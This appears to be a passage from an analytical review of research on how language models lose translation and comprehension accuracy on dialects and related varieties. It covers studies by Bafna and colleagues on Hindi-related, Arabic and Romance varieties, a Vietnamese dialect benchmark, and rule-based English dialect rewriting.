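Function words can be false friends too. Dutch *met* means "with", while English *met* is a verb. Javanese *kaya* means "like", but the same word in Indonesian means "rich". M2M-100 translated a Javanese phrase meaning "like some other experts" as "rich a handful of other experts", even though Javanese was one of its training languages. When the program replaced *kaya* and the word for "some" with their Indonesian equivalents, the translation was correct. Measures of form such as edit distance miss this kind of difference because they give *kaya* a distance of zero.

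## Whether the trends hold for combined differences and real languages

Most of the BLOOMZ slopes come from texts changed in only one way. Bhojpuri differs from Hindi in several ways, so predicting how much accuracy BLOOMZ loses on it also requires a rule for combining the separate effects. The simplest rule is to add them.

### Changing suffixes and words together

Bafna and colleagues measured one such combination in Hindi. They altered suffixes and function words at a rate of 0.5 each and replaced a growing share of the content words. In translation and XNLI, the loss was close to that from replacing content words alone. In XStoryCloze, it was closer to the sum of the two separate losses, and it exceeded that sum when they replaced many content words.

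They suggest that the total in the first two tasks may simply equal the larger of the two losses. Part of this follows from how the program works. It alters suffixes first and replaces words afterwards, so a replaced word loses its new suffix. At a suffix rate of 0.5 and a content-word rate of 0.3, a content word with one of the listed endings has three possible outcomes:

- it stays unchanged: (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) = 35%
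- it keeps its stem but has a new suffix: 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 35%
- an invented word replaces it: 30%

Without the replacements, 50% of these words would have a new suffix instead of 35%, so overwriting removes only three in ten of the suffix changes. At a rate of 0.5, suffix changes alone cause a loss of about 25–35%, averaged across languages, so the remaining ones should still add roughly 20 points to the loss if they had their usual effect. That is far more than the chance variation in translation losses between artificial versions of Hindi. Overwriting becomes the main explanation only at much higher replacement rates. If the program replaced 90% of content words, just 5% would have their original stem and a new suffix.

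The rest of the explanation is probably that errors overlap. If an invented word has already made BLOOMZ get a sentence wrong, a wrong tense lowers the score little further. Simple addition must also fail at some point because the loss can hardly exceed 100%. Suppose that word changes alone reduce the score by 60% and suffix changes alone reduce it by 30% (invented figures). The sum is 90%, and the larger of the two is 60%. If the suffix changes instead removed 30% of the score left after the word changes, the total loss would be 72%.

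The different result on XStoryCloze may be due to chance, a possibility Bafna and colleagues also mention. Losses on that task varied widely between artificial languages made with the same settings, so testing a few of them isn't enough to tell reliably whether the losses add up.

Losses from function words and content words added up in the earlier experiments. One likely reason is that the two changes affect different words, so neither can undo the other. Bafna and colleagues did not measure any combination that includes sound changes, which can damage the stems that suffix changes leave readable.

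### Which differences caused errors in Awadhi

The study of 70 Awadhi sentences shows how differences from Hindi combine in a real variety. BLOOMZ translated 27 of the sentences correctly. The table groups the other 43 by the difference that Bafna and colleagues judged to have caused the error.

| Difference from Hindi | Partly correct | Garbled or failed | Added content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
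| Suffixes and function words | 7 | 21 | 0 | 28 |
| Suffixes only | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Content words | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Function words only | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sounds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

They conclude that the model can handle a good deal of change in sounds, suffixes and function words, but fails in various ways when several changed suffixes and function words occur close together. Entirely different content words were rare in the sample, but seriously harmed the model's performance where they occurred.

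The first row seems to contradict the idea that only the larger loss counts. But the Hindi experiment always mixed suffix changes with altered function words and, in most settings, invented content words. It did not test the combination that matters most in Awadhi, suffix and function-word changes together, across a range of rates.

The counts also lack a comparison with the 27 correct translations. An estimated 67% of Awadhi function words and 26% of its suffixes differ from Hindi. If the changes are independent, a sentence with six function words and six suffixes has about an 84% chance of containing at least one change of each kind. Most sentences would then contain both, including many that BLOOMZ translated correctly, so finding both in 28 of the 43 faulty translations (65%) is weak evidence that the combination is especially harmful.

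### Estimating distances from word pairs

To place a real variety on the curves, Bafna and colleagues needed a list of its words paired with words of the reference language. They took these lists from Google Translate where it covered the variety, and otherwise used software that matches words in parallel sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences translated into about 200 languages. Their translation tests also come from FLORES-200.

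They then sort the differences in each pair. Any change in a function word counts towards the function-word distance. If two content words have the same stem but different endings, the pair counts towards the suffix distance. If the two words look very different and the variety's word does not exist in the reference language, the pair counts as a replaced content word. Changed letters in pairs that look similar count towards the sound distance.

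The last step is an average over units, which are suffixes, words or combinations of a sound and its neighbours:

estimated distance = sum of (times the unit changed / times it occurred) / number of units

Suppose a language has only two suffixes. One occurs in 100 word pairs and changes in 10 of them, while the other occurs in two pairs and changes in both. The estimated distance is (0.1 + 1) / 2 = 0.55, although only 12 of the 102 pairs have a new suffix.

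The rule for content words does not count differences in word choice. Hindi speakers usually say *kitāb* for "book" but also understand *pustak*, so always using *pustak* would not increase a variety's content-word distance. This is reasonable if the model knows both words.

The table gives the results for 13 of the 19 varieties in the study, with the loss in translation into English.

| Variety (reference language) | Sounds | Suffixes | Function words | Content words | Loss |
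|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magahi (Hindi) | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 27% |
| Awadhi (Hindi) | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 34% |
| Chhattisgarhi (Hindi) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 41% |
| Bhojpuri (Hindi) | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Maithili (Hindi) | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Malay (Indonesian) | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 12% |
| Galician (Spanish) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.22 | −10% |
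| Occitan (French) | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 33% |
| Danish (German) | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 60% |
| Icelandic (German) | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 90% |
| Najdi (Standard Arabic) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 13% |
| Iraqi (Standard Arabic) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 56% |
| Moroccan (Standard Arabic) | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 9% |

### How well the distances predict the loss

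Bafna and colleagues judged that real varieties generally follow the artificial trends, apart from a few outliers. Rank correlations are a simple way to check this. They compare two orderings of the same varieties, with 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite orders. These are the correlations between each distance and the loss, calculated from the published figures:

| Distance | Five relatives of Hindi | Eight Arabic varieties | All 19 varieties |
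|---|---|---|---|
| Content words | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| Function words | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Suffixes | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Sounds | −0.22 | −0.15 | 0.24 |

Content-word distance ranks the five relatives of Hindi in almost the same order as their accuracy loss, with only Bhojpuri and Maithili swapped. A match at least this close would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The sample is too small to show that content words cause the loss, because Bhojpuri and Maithili also have the highest function-word and suffix distances.

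In the full set, function words and suffixes predict the loss better than content words do. This result depends heavily on Danish, Swedish and Icelandic, which have both high distances and high losses. Without these three, the correlations with loss fall to about 0.28 for function words, 0.35 for suffixes and −0.10 for content words. The table therefore doesn't give a stable ranking of the four distances.

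A more direct test would generate artificial text with all four of Chhattisgarhi's distances at once, then compare average scores on it with scores on real Chhattisgarhi. This would test the distances and the way they combine at the same time. Bafna and colleagues generated artificial varieties of this kind, but used them only as examples and did not report scores. In the version with Chhattisgarhi's distances, the Hindi word for "rivers" became *sṭilejī*, and BLOOMZ translated a sentence about the Amazon's share of the world's river water as "Our planet's steel is in the ocean's 20% of the world's water".

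### Iraqi and Moroccan Arabic

The distances do not predict BLOOMZ's losses in Arabic at all, largely because of two varieties. BLOOMZ loses 56% on Iraqi Arabic, which is close to the standard language by these estimates. It loses only 9% on Moroccan Arabic, which has the highest content-word distance of the eight varieties. Without these two, the correlation between content-word distance and loss is about 0.55.

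Bafna and colleagues later tested two other models on the same varieties for *DialUp!*, which makes a comparison possible. (For Aya-23, the losses use each variety's best score without training on artificial dialects.)

| Arabic variety | Content-word distance | BLOOMZ loss | M2M-100 loss | Aya-23 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Najdi | 0.02 | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Yemeni | 0.06 | 15% | 17% | 11% |
| Iraqi | 0.09 | 56% | 24% | 15% |
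| Egyptian | 0.19 | 40% | 39% | 24% |
| Tunisian | 0.20 | 21% | 40% | 30% |
| South Levantine | 0.21 | 31% | 17% | 2% |
| North Levantine | 0.21 | 20% | 27% | 13% |
| Moroccan | 0.32 | 9% | 60% | 38% |

In both other models, Moroccan has the highest loss and Iraqi a moderate one. The rank correlation between loss and content-word distance is about 0.7 for M2M-100 and 0.5 for Aya-23. Distance therefore helps predict losses in Arabic, and the two strange results are specific to BLOOMZ or to how it was tested.

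The causes of the high loss on Iraqi Arabic and the low loss on Moroccan Arabic are unknown. Bafna and colleagues name Iraqi Arabic as an outlier and suggest that outliers arise because the model saw some of the variety in training. That would make the loss smaller, so it could explain the low Moroccan loss but not the high Iraqi one.

The four relatives of Hindi that all three models translated show a more consistent pattern. Magahi has the lowest loss in each model and Chhattisgarhi the second lowest. Maithili has the highest loss in BLOOMZ and M2M-100, and Bhojpuri has the highest in Aya-23. This pattern is better evidence that distance predicts loss than any single model's scores, but it still doesn't separate the effects of the four kinds of distance.

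### Problems with the test sentences

*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) notes that BLOOMZ's developers trained it on FLORES without specifying the translation directions. *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) left BLOOMZ out of its FLORES results because the model had been trained on FLORES.

BLOOMZ's scores also look suspiciously high. It scored 56 BLEU on Hindi, 55 on Standard Arabic and 60 on Indonesian, while Aya-23, a newer model of similar size, scored 35, 38 and 42. Some of the gap could come from scoring methods or from the 300 sentences that Bafna and colleagues selected, but it would be surprising if the older model were that much better at translation.

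Artificial languages don't solve this problem. BLOOMZ's training data can't have included the altered Hindi sentences, but it may have included the English translations that count as correct answers. If the model can identify a sentence from a few surviving names and content words, it can reproduce the English without translating the rest. The translation slopes may then partly measure how much alteration it takes to make a sentence unrecognisable, which could make them too shallow or too steep. The similar average slopes in XNLI and XStoryCloze are some reassurance, although those tasks are noisier.

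Leaked data may also explain why BLOOMZ did better on Galician than on Spanish. But in the tests for *DialUp!*, so did M2M-100 (37.5 on Galician and 26.8 on Spanish) and Aya-23 (35.5 and 31.0). M2M-100 also did far better on Portuguese (45.8) and Catalan (42.7) than on Spanish, even though Spanish has plenty of training text.

The Spanish test sentences may therefore be harder to turn back into the expected English. For example, one English original says a doctor "cautioned that the research is still in its early days", while the Spanish version says he "indicated" that it is in its "initial stage". A perfect translation of the Spanish would match few of the original words, so it would get a low BLEU score. If the Galician translators stayed closer to the English, Galician would score higher for that reason alone. The negative loss would then reflect how people translated the test rather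 than how well the model understands either language.

The Arabic tests have the opposite problem, because some of the varieties differ too little from the standard. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced FLORES-200, says that translators produced some of the Arabic versions by adapting existing text. Of these, Tunisian differs most from Standard Arabic, and Najdi is almost identical to it. Srivastava and Chiang report that Laurie Burchell, a researcher at Common Crawl, warned that the Iraqi and Yemeni versions also overlap substantially with the standard text. When they left out Najdi, Iraqi and Yemeni, their average dialect scores in topic classification fell by 1 to 2 points.

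This makes the 56% loss for Iraqi even harder to understand. Najdi's text is almost identical to Standard Arabic, yet its estimated sound distance is 0.05, the same as for Awadhi and Magahi. Most of that 0.05 is probably error, for instance from wrongly matched words. If estimates for other varieties contain errors of a similar size, differences between 0.03 and 0.07 mean little, and the weak correlations between sound distance and loss are no evidence that sound changes are harmless.

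### Help from other languages

Real varieties contain every kind of change, yet Bafna and colleagues found that models lose less accuracy on many of them than on artificial languages with only one kind, especially compared with the curves for content and function words. For example, suffix changes alone should lower the score on Occitan by about 37–51% relative to French, but the total drop is 33%.

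They give three reasons. First, a word that differs from its counterpart in the reference language may exist in another language the model has learned. Where French has *changement* ("change"), one Occitan text has *cambiar*, which is also a Spanish word. Second, a word may resemble a synonym in the reference language, as Occitan *qualques* resembles French *quelques* ("some"). Third, the model's training data may include some text in the variety itself. None of this helps with an invented word such as *devasalv*.

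Distance from a single reference language ignores the other languages a model handles well, which is a serious limitation when using the curves to predict scores. Occitan is close to Catalan and Spanish as well as French, so its distance from French overstates how unfamiliar it is. Distance from the nearest language the model handles well, chosen separately for each word, might predict the loss better. A model trained on English and Swedish could also do better on Danish than one trained only on German.

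Bafna and colleagues interpret the gap between the losses on real and artificial languages as a measure of what a model gains from other languages and from traces of the tested variety in its training data. That interpretation requires accurate distances and clean tests, and neither is certain here.

### Dialect text written by people

Tests that use text rewritten by native speakers avoid the artificial languages' implausible forms. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had people from six dialect regions rewrite each of 400 standard Vietnamese items in their own dialect. The resulting benchmark, VialectBench, has 2,400 dialect items for four tasks: recognising emotions, inference, and answering open and multiple-choice questions about a text. They tested ten models, from Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o.

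The average score fell by 2.82 percentage points. If the multiple-choice questions have four options, that is a loss of roughly 6% of the above-chance score on standard Vietnamese. The largest drop, 6.17 points, was for the dialects of Quảng Bình, Quảng Trị and Huế in central Vietnam. Scores on northern dialects, which are closest to the standard, rose by 0.42 points.

Tran and colleagues also measured how unusual each dialect is for a small language model by dividing the model's perplexity on the dialect text by its perplexity on the standard text.

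| Dialect region | Perplexity ratio | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.93 | +0.4 |
| South | 1.49 | −1.8 |
| Thanh Hóa | 1.91 | −2.2 |
| South-central coast | 1.90 | −2.4 |
| Nghệ An and Hà Tĩnh | 2.73 | −4.7 |
| Quảng Bình to Huế | 3.33 | −6.2 |

(The changes for the South, Thanh Hóa and the south-central coast are calculated from the scores of the ten models.) The two columns give almost the same order, so the loss rises gradually with distance here too, in text that no program altered. But perplexity doesn't show which kind of difference is responsible, and it also depends on how much dialect text was in the small model's training data.

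The drop is small partly because Tran and colleagues rewrote only the question or the statement the model has to judge, and left the longer passages in standard Vietnamese. A user who writes entirely in dialect may see larger losses. On the other hand, they chose sentences with many words that vary by region, which probably increased the drop.

Some of the drop may come from changes in the items' meaning rather than from dialect. Reviewers found that 6.5% of the rewritten items did not keep the original meaning and another 21.4% kept it only partly. Unless later corrections fixed these items, models may have lost points for correctly answering a slightly different question.

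Average scores also hide changes that cancel out. In the central dialects, harmful flips, where a model's right answer becomes wrong, averaged 6.54%, but the net drop was only about 3.9 points because some wrong answers became right.

### Rule-based English dialects

*Trans-EnV* covers far more varieties by using a language model to rewrite sentences. The model's instructions come from a database in which linguists recorded 235 grammatical features across 77 varieties of English. For each feature, the model checks whether a sentence allows the change and, if so, makes it. A second model rejects any change that alters the meaning. For example, "There are 66 fish in the fish tank" becomes "There's 66 fishs in the fish tank" after two such changes.

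The largest drops were 12.5% for a dialect and 46.3% for a variety of learners' English. These are worst cases, so they are not comparable with the average loss of 2.82 points in Vietnamese. Losses were greater on tasks that require reasoning, but models specialised in reasoning tended to lose less.

The program made more changes per question for learners' English and also simplified the vocabulary, which may explain the much larger maximum drop in accuracy. In one maths problem, it removed plural endings and small words, changing the opening from "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" to "Joe has twice many car Robert". The removed endings and words carry part of the comparison the model needs to solve the problem. A drop of this kind therefore does not measure only unfamiliarity, because human readers may also find the sentence ambiguous.

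### Whether newer models lose less

Within VialectBench, stronger models lost less. Averaged over the six dialects in Tran and colleagues' results, scores fell by 4.5 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 2.7 for the 7-billion-parameter one and 1.0 for GPT-4o. Most of the tasks had about 100 standard items, so one changed answer moves a score by about a point, which makes GPT-4o's drop close to zero. On the open questions, GPT-4o scored higher in the dialect of Nghệ An and Hà Tĩnh (86.2) than in standard Vietnamese (83.2).

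Translation shows less progress. On the four relatives of Hindi that all three models translated, the average loss was 62% for M2M-100 (2020), 40% for BLOOMZ (2022) and 41% for Aya-23 (2024). Leaked test sentences may have inflated BLOOMZ's scores, so the true trend could be better. In Arabic, the average loss was 28% for M2M-100, 26% for BLOOMZ and 17% for Aya-23.

The best models available at the end of 2026 are far stronger at most tasks than any of these, including GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. They probably lose less accuracy on well-documented dialects, if only because they were trained on more text in those dialects. It is harder to guess how much less they lose on a variety with almost no written text.

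Comparisons over time also depend on how researchers word their prompts. Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Testing the Boundaries of LLMs*, found that large models did well at reading comprehension in dialects but followed instructions less well when labelling parts of speech. Small changes to the prompt could change their scores a lot. A low dialect score may therefore reflect a confusing instruction, and a newer model might score higher by following the instruction without understanding the dialect any better.

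Developers test recent models on dialects. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports translation from eight Arabic dialects into English. The evaluation of its successor, *Jais 3* (2026), includes a set of 3,135 exam questions available in five dialects. It also uses an updated version of FLORES with eight dialects, so the overlap between the Arabic versions of FLORES remains a concern.

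Such tests produce one score per dialect, so they can show that a model does worse in Moroccan than in Egyptian Arabic, but not whether differences in sounds, suffixes or words are responsible. VialectBench has the same limitation, and it could not test suffix changes in any case because Vietnamese words have no inflectional endings.

One test in *Jais 3* isolates a single difference. It contains 14,455 exam questions in two versions that differ only in whether the text includes diacritics, the marks that show short vowels and other details of pronunciation in Arabic. Any difference in score must come from the spelling. Other kinds of change could be tested the same way if native speakers wrote three dialect versions of each question, one changing only the function words, one only the suffixes and one only the content words. The ranking measured on BLOOMZ still needs a test of this kind on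 current models.
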